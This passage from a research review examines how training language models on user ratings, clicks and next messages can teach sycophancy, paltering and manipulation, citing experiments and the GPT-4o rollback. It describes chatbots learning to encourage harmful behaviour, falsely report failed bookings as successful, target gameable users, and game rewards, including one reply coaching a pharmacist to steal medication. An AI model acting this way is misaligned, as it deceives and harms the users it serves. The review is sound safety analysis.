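The setting strongly favored this outcome because the buyer could not check a feature before rating the reply, so a false claim could earn the same approval as a true one. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, misleading language increased by only about 8 to 10 percentage points in each of four categories. Those figures are less reliable because a language model assigned the categories, and people who tried the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

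One of the four categories was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as by listing only the court cases that tenants won. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims did similar harm to buyers' decisions. After training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful category.

Results on a commercial model were more mixed. Sharma and colleagues tracked several forms of sycophancy while optimising replies against Claude 2's reward model. As reinforcement learning continued, feedback on users' writing became more biased towards what the users liked, and the model repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies, the model repeated fewer mistakes and agreed less often with wrong answers that users suggested. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement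 learning began, so earlier training had contributed to it.

Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A flattering reply from a released product could therefore have causes other than ratings. To show that ratings taught a model to flatter, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training, as Liang and colleagues did.

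### Giving the rater more to go on

If the buyer rated the assistant after the product arrived, a false claim about the product's features would usually no longer raise the rating. In an earlier paper, Liang and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The rater sees the consequences of following the advice, which can be simulated, before scoring the reply.

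Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of right replies and 65% of wrong ones on first reading. If seeing the consequences before scoring exposes three-quarters of the wrong replies that raters would have approved, the false positive rate falls from 65% to about 16%. Each additional percentage point of accuracy then raises approval by 0.64 points, up from 0.15. The horizon can stay at one, because the only change is in what the rater knows when giving the score.

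Hindsight helps only with errors that the consequences reveal, and a tenant may never trace a lost deposit to the wrong answer. Consequences also depend on luck, so good advice can end badly and be rated poorly. Simulating the consequences avoids a wait of weeks or months, but the score then depends on how accurately the simulator predicts what would have happened. A simulator that made the same thirty-day error as the model would confirm the wrong answer.

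In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and the rater decides after hearing the objection instead of waiting for an outcome. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers also compared two replies, but neither reply answered the other, and the crowdworkers struggled most on the hardest misconceptions. A rebuttal could direct the rater to the exact claim that is wrong. In the tenant's case, the second model could point out that the cited section says fourteen days.

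The judge would then have two conflicting accounts of a statute and still need to find out which was true. In the debate research that Wen and colleagues cited in their defence, a tool confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Such a tool can settle disputes about a text that both sides accept as the authority, but not disputes about which evidence matters. Debate with equal word limits also removes the advantage of making more claims than an opponent can, but the more persuasive side can still win when the judge can't check either side's claims.

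Another option is to spend more effort on the prompts where raters go wrong. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, analyses how many comparisons this would take. Raters are biased on a share α of prompts, and ε measures how far their choices on those prompts depart from an even split. If a flag identifies the biased prompts, the number of prompts a developer must go through to reduce the expected loss from γ to η is at most:

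Q = log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

Suppose 5% of prompts are affected, ε is 0.1 and the developer wants to cut the loss to a tenth. The developer then needs about 115 comparisons on flagged prompts, which means going through about 2,300 prompts. If the flag catches only half of the affected prompts, the developer must go through twice as many.

The procedure collects extra comparisons and follows the majority. This corrects for random errors, but not for a mistake that most raters share. Suppose 60% of lay raters prefer the thirty-day answer wherever the tenant lives. Their votes look the same in a place where the limit is thirty days and in one where it is fourteen, so more votes can't reveal which answer is right. Gaikwad avoids this problem by assuming that the recorded outcomes differ between the two cases, which might not be true of real annotators' votes.

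Flagged prompts would therefore have to go to better-informed raters. The researchers who checked Hosking and colleagues' assertive replies found errors about eleven times as often as the annotators did, which suggests that careful raters can catch many errors that others miss. Gaikwad's flag also has the advantage of depending only on the prompt. If developers instead asked raters to pass on replies that seemed doubtful, the most convincing errors would never reach an expert. A rule that sends every question about legal deadlines to a lawyer applies however convincing the answer sounds. But such a rule costs more, and it can't catch mistakes on subjects that nobody thought to flag.

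### Correcting the reward

Developers can leave the raters alone and correct a known bias in the reward. Raters and reward models often favor long replies, for example, so a developer might subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with such a penalty:

adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

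The replies became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. The result held across four training runs at each setting.

In an invented example, a correct reply with several qualifications runs to 300 tokens and scores 3, while an unqualified, wrong reply takes 100 tokens and scores 2. With λ at 1, the adjusted scores are 0 and 1, so the wrong reply ranks higher. Qualifications add length, so a length penalty is partly a penalty on caution. The experiment used no human raters, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that people would catch fewer of the mistakes in the more confident replies.

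Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and agreement tend to occur together, and a policy that can no longer gain from one may gain from another. They prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't distinguish a successful correction from one that has replaced one bias with another, because the trained policy writes different replies from those in the test. They examined 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had worked. They recommend checking the replies a model writes after optimisation and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. These checks can reveal a substitution only if the new feature is among those measured.

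If developers replace raters with an AI judge, the bias may come from the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each quality. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with emphasis and 36.9% with suppression, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The difference was small, but agreement was higher with emphasis for all 20 qualities, and the gap grew during training. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the direction varied.

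### Checking the answer without a reader

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, as in Wen and colleagues' control experiment. It can run code against tests, compare a number with a known solution or look up a product's features in a table. Making a false claim more convincing then doesn't raise its score, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

The protection covers only what is checked. A reward for choosing the right option, for example, does not depend on the explanation that comes with it. Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as advice on whether to take a dispute to court, has no answer key. Paltering is especially hard to check automatically, because a program that compared each of the assistant's statements with the product table would find them all true even if the assistant had left out the fault that mattered most to the buyer.

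## What happened when models were trained on users' own feedback

Users can rate any reply they read, even when the question has no answer key. Companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users for free, and training on them could make customers happier and replies more personal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such clicks when some users approve of harmful replies. They call a user gameable if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. In two of their four settings, the conversation ended after one reply, so that reply could be rewarded only for its own rating, not for any later one.

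### Four simulated services

Language models simulated the users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings, each introducing a user and a problem. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training.

| Setting | Turns | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
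|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence | Encourage the behaviour |
| Political-questions | 1 | Asks a political question that reveals their own views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
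| Action-advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |

A second language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into its instructions. For conversations about overspending, they wrote that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend and that other users wanted it to tell them not to. In the booking setting, they wrote that the user didn't like errors.

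They then converted the ratings into clicks, counting the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. For every 160 conversations, this gave ten of each, and they didn't use the other 140 in training.

### Learning from single clicks

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, but users normally see and rate only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each reply. Like direct preference optimisation, KTO adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. It is named after the two psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired its formula.

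For each labelled reply, KTO compares the current policy with a reference copy of the model:

ρ = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If training has made the reply more likely, ρ is positive. Leaving out optional weights, training tries to increase these values:

value of a thumbs-up reply = σ(β(ρ − z))

value of a thumbs-down reply = σ(β(z − ρ))

Here z estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference copy on average, so only changes beyond this drift count. Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1. If z is 0 and the policy makes a thumbs-up reply ten times as likely, the reply's value rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. Making a thumbs-down reply ten times less likely raises its value by the same amount. A reply affects training less the further its probability has already moved in the desired direction, because σ levels off.

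After each round of KTO, the updated chatbot held new conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising. In the two-turn settings, they averaged the ratings and gave both replies the same label, so the first reply could earn credit for the user's later satisfaction. A reply in the one-turn settings couldn't earn such credit, which makes those settings contextual bandits.

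### What one-step reward allowed

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all these conversations, except for some action-advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge how harmful the replies were. For action-advice, they counted how often the simulated user went ahead with the harmful action, and this rose greatly.

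One therapy-talk user was a pharmacist with a gambling addiction who was considering selling medication from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as a temporary loan and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. This was a single reply, so the training couldn't have rewarded it for anything she did afterwards.

Similar increases appeared in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which trained models only to imitate the best-rated conversations, produced similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably. The results therefore don't depend on KTO or on one particular model.

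The one-turn settings show that a model trained on a one-step reward can learn to harm users in return for approval. They are weaker evidence that it learns to change the rater's mind, because gameable users already had a fixed wish for encouragement, written into their instructions, and the chatbot learned to satisfy it. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what a person values.

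A false report of a successful booking is closer to the tenant's case. The user can't see that the tool failed and approves of the report because they believe it. Although this setting had two turns, the user's approval came immediately after the lie, so a one-step reward would have encouraged it too.

### One, two and ten turns

In action-advice, influencing the user could also raise a later rating. The researchers had designed the setting so that a user who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience. The user then tended to rate the next reply more highly, and the chatbot's first reply received part of the credit for that rating. One-step training would remove this particular reward, as expected from the argument for short horizons.

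In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over up to ten turns of conversation rather than one or two, although we might expect longer conversations to produce more. They blame unstable training and conclude that their method wasn't good enough at optimising over many turns. Part of the difficulty may be that all the replies in a conversation share one label, so a poor reply in a highly rated conversation counts as a good one.

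This result isn't evidence that a ten-turn reward is as safe as a one-turn reward. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

### Targeting 2% of users

Real users differ, and many people with an addiction would value honest advice over encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with mixtures of gameable and other users. The chatbot could read notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

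Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. In one example, it gave a man with a methamphetamine addiction opposite advice depending on which character traits appeared in the notes about him.

We can see why this pays by comparing expected ratings. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by u, compared with a good reply, and lowers any other user's rating by v. If the probability that this user is gameable is g, the harmful reply has the higher expected rating when:

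g·u > (1 − g)·v

If u and v are equal, giving everyone harmful replies raises the average rating only when g is above 50%, so it would lower the average when only 2% of users are gameable. But suppose that 90% of gameable users mention trusting the chatbot completely, and only 1% of other users do. A user who mentions this then has about a 65% chance of being gameable. The policy with the highest expected rating gives those users the harmful reply and everyone else the good one.

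The chatbot learned harmful behaviour even when the notes didn't describe users as "gullible". In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original descriptions, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful.

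When the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the users in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When the openings were identical, it had to rely on what the user wrote next, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. So a longer conversation can make targeting easier by revealing more about the user, apart from any effect of the horizon on credit assignment.

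The share of gameable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the chatbot treated them. In a forum post about the study, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the absolute number of examples matters more than the share, though they didn't test this separately. If so, a large service could collect enough examples even from a very small minority.

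### Why standard tests missed it

Targeted harm is easy to miss in a random sample. If a chatbot behaves harmfully with only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained models. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and models trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. For action-advice, sycophancy scores improved while the harmful behaviour got worse.

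The test prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. In reply to a comment on the forum post, the researchers guessed that adding a gameable user's character traits to the prompts would produce much worse scores. Developers could easily run this check if they knew which cues to add, but a model can learn during training to respond to cues as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

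The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being in the user's interest, and occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user's weaknesses. This may not be evidence of intention, because the prompt pressed the model to keep explaining its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at a reply.

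### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to preserve the models' good behaviour by mixing ordinary safety training into each round, using two public datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. In therapy-talk, however, the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

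Another option is to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the filter and tried several sets of instructions, including a detailed list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of bad behaviour. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best and none solved the problem in every setting.

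In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting nearly every therapy-talk conversation. The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from the borderline examples that remained. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently earn more approval, training may push the model toward replies more indulgent than any the filter allowed. Developers would then have to look for harmful trends in the ratings as well as harmful replies.

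In the booking setting, the filter missed much of the harm. The researchers had told it that users couldn't see tool errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll describes a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The chatbot replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film.

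Carroll compares this process to whack-a-mole, because removing one harmful behaviour leaves the reward for pleasing the user in place. The comparison fits the booking results well, but it fits therapy-talk less well, where the original behaviour came back despite the filter.

### How realistic the simulation was

The study used small models and no real users, and its settings strongly favored the harmful outcome. For example, the booking tool always failed. The chatbot was also told to handle errors "gracefully" and that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned it. A real assistant might be less likely to lie without those hints. The researchers evaluated the highest-reward version of each model, as they expected a developer to do, but a cautious developer might stop training earlier.

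Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real users give gameable feedback. That argument depends on the targeting experiment and on whether real people reward replies that harm them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

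In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the riskier of two replies. Training on user ratings or on the reward model's scores could therefore encourage such replies, but the researchers didn't test this. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and some people may sincerely want an assistant to decide for them.

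Among users who later described what had happened, those who had sent personal messages written by Claude often regretted it, so asking them for a rating a day later might have corrected the first one. Most of those who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed still believed them and would probably have given just as favorable a rating later.

### Training on real users' reactions

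In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model on real users' reactions and tested it on the public. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply, but only about one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these hearts, then used it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter model.

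They compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million prompts for each. The baseline gave no weight to predicted hearts. A moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered scores from the helpfulness reward model by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, to about 1.28 per thousand replies, and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. Safety scores also fell.

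The new versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also said goodbye more often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the larger one. In some conversations, the most heavily optimised version said goodbye after every message.

These farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If the additional farewells received hearts at the same rate, they would account for only about 7% of the 28% rise. Han and colleagues think the change in tone contributed to the rest. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where warmth may be part of what users want.

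A heart is a rating of one reply, so this experiment shows that one-step reward can change how real people respond to a released chatbot. It doesn't establish that the chatbot manipulated them, and because the results are averages over all users or over types of conversation, they can't show whether a small group received harmful encouragement. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, because people rarely send hearts to a chatbot that turns down a request. They relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

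### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also combined users' reactions with other rewards in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

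OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, among other things. The first account describes thumbs data as a normal part of OpenAI's training, so the additional signal was apparently new, but the use of clicks was not.

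OpenAI confirms that it added this signal but is more cautious about its effect. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

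An invented example shows how adding one reward can weaken the effect of another. Suppose a candid reply scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. If the thumbs-up signal has 20% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the candid reply wins by 1.6 to 1.4. At 30%, the totals reverse and the flattering reply wins, although neither reply's score on the primary signal has changed.

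Neither account reports results for the same update trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data. The accounts also don't show that the model targeted particular users, as the simulated therapist did. The episode is consistent with the theory that single ratings can reward flattery, and OpenAI's explanation supports that theory, but the explanation isn't a controlled test.

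OpenAI is clearer about why it released the update. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests the company used for release decisions measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, those who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to rely on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

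These A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between replies, and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, these tests are likely to favor a flattering model for the same reason that training does.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for optimising language models for users' wellbeing, cites the rollback as further evidence that sycophancy is not an edge case. The rollback shows that a large developer with several layers of testing could miss the problem, but one company's experience can't establish how common it is.

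OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but it didn't promise to stop training on users' clicks. Han and colleagues also want to optimize for long-term measures, including whether users keep coming back. As with longer horizons for recommender systems, such measures could penalize flattery that people come to regret but reward a chatbot for making them dependent on it.

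## Whether scoring the user's next message is a small step from rating replies

Users of Meta's chatbot heart few of its replies but answer a large share of them. Han and colleagues mention that developers could also train on the mood of the user's next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether they return the next day. A developer who already trains on ratings might treat the next message as one more rating that costs nothing to collect. Whether this would be a small change depends partly on how the developer turns a message into a number.

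### Turning a message into a score

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 26.5% repeated a request with some feedback, such as a correction or a missing detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

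Jin and colleagues expect these proportions to change as models improve. But in conversations like these, retries with feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to one, so a model scored on next messages could gain more by avoiding corrections than by earning praise. It could avoid them by answering correctly or by giving wrong answers that the user has no reason to doubt.

The simplest scoring rule checks for particular words. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, use one in an assistant that remembers how each user likes to work. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the next message count as −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" count for up to +1. A program also measures how similar in meaning that message is to the user's previous one. If the similarity is below 0.2, where the maximum is 1, the user has probably changed the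 subject, so the program shrinks the score.

The language model in this system never changes. The score adjusts a set of numbers for each user, and these help select which of that user's remembered preferences go into the prompt. In a test with simulated users, 26.4% of sessions ran out of turns before the assistant finished the task, compared with 44.3% for the same system without those numbers. So even a score based on a crude word count can be useful.

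*Follow-up likelihood*, another method, needs no user at all. The researchers behind *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) wrote 30 pleased and 30 displeased follow-ups, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" A language model then estimates how likely each one would be after a given reply:

score = average log-probability of the pleased follow-ups − average log-probability of the displeased ones

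If the averages are −12 and −15, the reply scores 3. These scores agreed with existing human and AI judgements about as well as strong reward models did. But the method, like a frozen reward model, scores a prediction of how someone would react.

Jin and colleagues use the content of the user's message instead of reducing it to a number. When a user asks for another attempt and gives feedback, a language model rewrites the first reply using that feedback. A filter removes rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, and training then makes each remaining rewrite more likely and its original less likely. If a user had to ask for more details, the model learns to include them the first time.

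Trying to elicit thanks doesn't help under this method, because praise produces no rewrite. However, the method also misses mistakes that the user doesn't notice. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the data with replies from a smaller model, so the users' feedback was originally about different text.

### Adding reactions to a checked result

Some developers can check whether a conversation achieved its purpose, for example by looking in the database to see whether a flight was booked correctly. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), a method that combines such a check with the user's reactions.

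A simulated user attaches a private label to each message. Confirming something, closing the conversation or supplying information that the assistant asked for counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal counts as −1, and a vague message counts as 0. The label applies to everything the assistant did since the user's previous message, and to nothing earlier. Training compares several attempts at the same task, and slightly simplified, the credit for each stretch of the assistant's work is:

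credit = (R − average R) / spread of R + 0.5 · (f − average f) / spread of f

R is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, f is the reaction label, and the spread is the standard deviation. Training makes text with positive credit more likely.

Compared with training on R alone, FACA raised average success across nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. In a single run with the smaller model, the gain disappeared when the researchers randomised the labels or attached them to the wrong stretch of work. The reactions therefore contained information about which steps had helped.

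Even with the check on the result, training can still reward pleasing the user. Suppose four attempts all fail, and three of the simulated users object while the fourth is satisfied. The first term is zero because the results are identical. With labels of −1, −1, −1 and +1, the attempt that satisfied its user gets about +0.87 and the others get about −0.29, so training reinforces that attempt even though it failed.

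In the training logs, all attempts had the same result in 39% of the smaller model's groups and 31% of the larger model's. Some of these groups contained only successes, and groups with only failures became rarer during training. Zhao and colleagues limited the weight on reactions to 0.5 so that checked results would dominate overall, but they acknowledge that this only reduces the risk of reward hacking.

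### Scoring one exchange by hand

Hao and colleagues kept their language model frozen, so their rule can't change how it writes, but a developer could use the same rule to train a model's replies. The table applies the rule to four possible answers to the tenant, using only the four keywords quoted above and assuming that no message counts as a change of subject. The last column gives the FACA label that best fits each message.

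| Reply to the tenant | What the tenant writes next | Keyword score | FACA label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty days (wrong), citing a statute | "OK, I'll wait thirty days for my deposit." | 0 | +1 |
| The same, plus "If that helped, a quick thanks lets me know." | "Thanks, I'll wait thirty days for my deposit." | +1 | +1 |
| Fourteen days (correct) | "That's incorrect. My landlord said thirty." | −1 | −1 |
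| "Which state do you live in?" | The name of the state | 0 | +1 |

The first two replies give the tenant the same wrong information. The second scores higher because it gets the tenant to type a particular word, not because the tenant is better informed or more satisfied. A reply that ends "Say 'continue' and I'll draft the letter" could raise its score the same way while looking like ordinary help.

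Suppose that 20% of tenants thank the chatbot unprompted, 10% object and the rest use none of the keywords. The average score is 0.1. If asking for thanks raises the share who thank it to 50%, the average rises to 0.4. Fixing every mistake that led to an objection would add only 0.1, assuming those tenants then wrote something neutral. Training would therefore reward asking for thanks more than improving accuracy.

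Meta's experiment with hearts suggests that training can produce this kind of shortcut, since the chatbot learned to say goodbye, which invites a heart, before users had finished. Asking for thanks is similar, but it invites a word instead.

The FACA label is the same for the first two replies, because the tenant accepts the answer either way. But it ranks both wrong answers above the correct one. A check on the final result would correct this if the developer had a record of the legal limit in each state, but developers have no such record for most requests for advice.

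One advantage of scoring reactions is that it can reward clarifying questions. FACA gives the question full credit as soon as the tenant supplies the missing fact, whereas ratings of single replies can discourage such questions. Han and colleagues found that both versions of the chatbot trained on hearts ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

### Annotators and users as judges

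Replacing annotators' ratings with users' next messages changes two things. The person who asked the question becomes the judge, and the score records what that person does rather than a deliberate rating. Training on clicks makes only the first change, as the table shows.

| | Annotator's rating | User's click | User's next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Someone paid to follow written instructions | The person who asked | The person who asked, though a program decides what they meant |
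| What they can check | The text, and sources they have time to read | The text, their own situation and anything they try first | The same as for a click |
| What the model knows about them | Usually nothing | The conversation and any stored memories | The same as for a click |
| Whether they live with the consequences | No | Yes, though often only after clicking | Yes, though often only after writing |
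| What the score records | A judgement | A judgement | Behaviour, which may not express a judgement |

A model that knows something about its judge can tailor its replies to that person. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will evaluate it, so training can only reinforce tactics that work on annotators on average. They therefore expect annotators to be harder to game than users. The main exception they give is annotators who hold the conversation themselves, because what they write can reveal what they like.

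A model can score higher if it knows who is rating it. Let S(y, i) be the score that person i would give reply y. A model that can't tell people apart can average at most max E[S(y, i)], the average score of the highest-scoring single reply. A model that can tell them apart can choose the highest-scoring reply for each person and average up to E[max S(y, i)], which is never smaller. So harmful replies can raise the average rating when only gameable users get them, even if giving them to everyone would lower it.

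This advantage already exists with clicks, so a developer who trains on users' thumbs-ups doesn't create it by adding next messages. But the developer does start to count behaviour as judgement. People say thanks out of politeness, stop replying because dinner is ready, and change their minds for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a change of goal may have an outside cause, but FACA still counts it against the preceding work. If widely used, such a rule would give a model an incentive to keep people from changing their minds.

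Scoring the user's next message also provides more usable reactions. Praise and retries with feedback together make up about 28% of user messages in WildChat, whereas users give hearts to about 0.1% of replies on Meta's chatbot. These figures come from different products and count slightly different things, but the gap is large enough that a next-message reward would probably have far more data on small groups of users. A developer could use that data to serve those groups well, or training on it could teach the model what they can be led to approve.

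### One-turn rewards that look further ahead

A developer could also train on single replies while scoring each one by what it's likely to achieve over the rest of the conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025; called Iterative PPO in an earlier version) shows how to do this with ordinary single-turn tools. Its examples of outcomes include completing a task, resolving a customer's problem and making a sale.

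The developer first releases the current policy, π, and logs complete conversations. For each reply, the developer computes a return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that came after it. The developer then trains a model to predict this return from the transcript s and the reply y. The prediction estimates Q(s, y), the value that multi-turn training uses. Finally, the developer freezes the model and uses its predictions as the reward for single-turn training. The developer releases the new policy to users and repeats the cycle.

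Jiang and colleagues prove that this improves results over whole conversations if the new policy, π′, does at least as well as the old one on each single turn:

E[Q(s, y) | y from π′] ≥ E[Q(s, y) | y from π] for every transcript s

To see why, suppose the new policy writes only the next reply and the old one finishes the conversation. By assumption, the expected result is at least as good as if the old policy had written everything. If the new policy also writes the following reply, the same assumption applies, so the expected result can't get worse. Repeating this step for every turn replaces the old policy completely. In practice, both the predictions and the training contain errors, which weaken the guarantee.

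In an invented sales conversation, the choice of score changes which reply gets the higher reward. A pushy reply has a 10% chance of an immediate purchase and otherwise ends the conversation. A friendly reply never leads to an immediate purchase, but it earns the customer's trust and has a 30% chance of a purchase two messages later. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, that later purchase is worth 0.81. If the reward is whether the next message contains a purchase, the pushy reply scores 0.1 on average and the friendly reply scores 0. If the reward is the predicted return, the friendly reply scores about 0.24 and the pushy reply scores 0.1.

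Both versions use one-step episodes in training, but in the second, the reply gets credit for changing the customer in a way that brings benefits later. The no-influence argument depends on one-step episodes ruling this out, which they do only if the score contains no forecast of later events.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method in six negotiation settings in which language models played both sides, and it outperformed the single-turn and multi-turn methods they compared it with. They didn't test it on real customers or measure manipulation, but they describe how a company could run it through a series of A/B tests that track outcomes such as the number of purchases.

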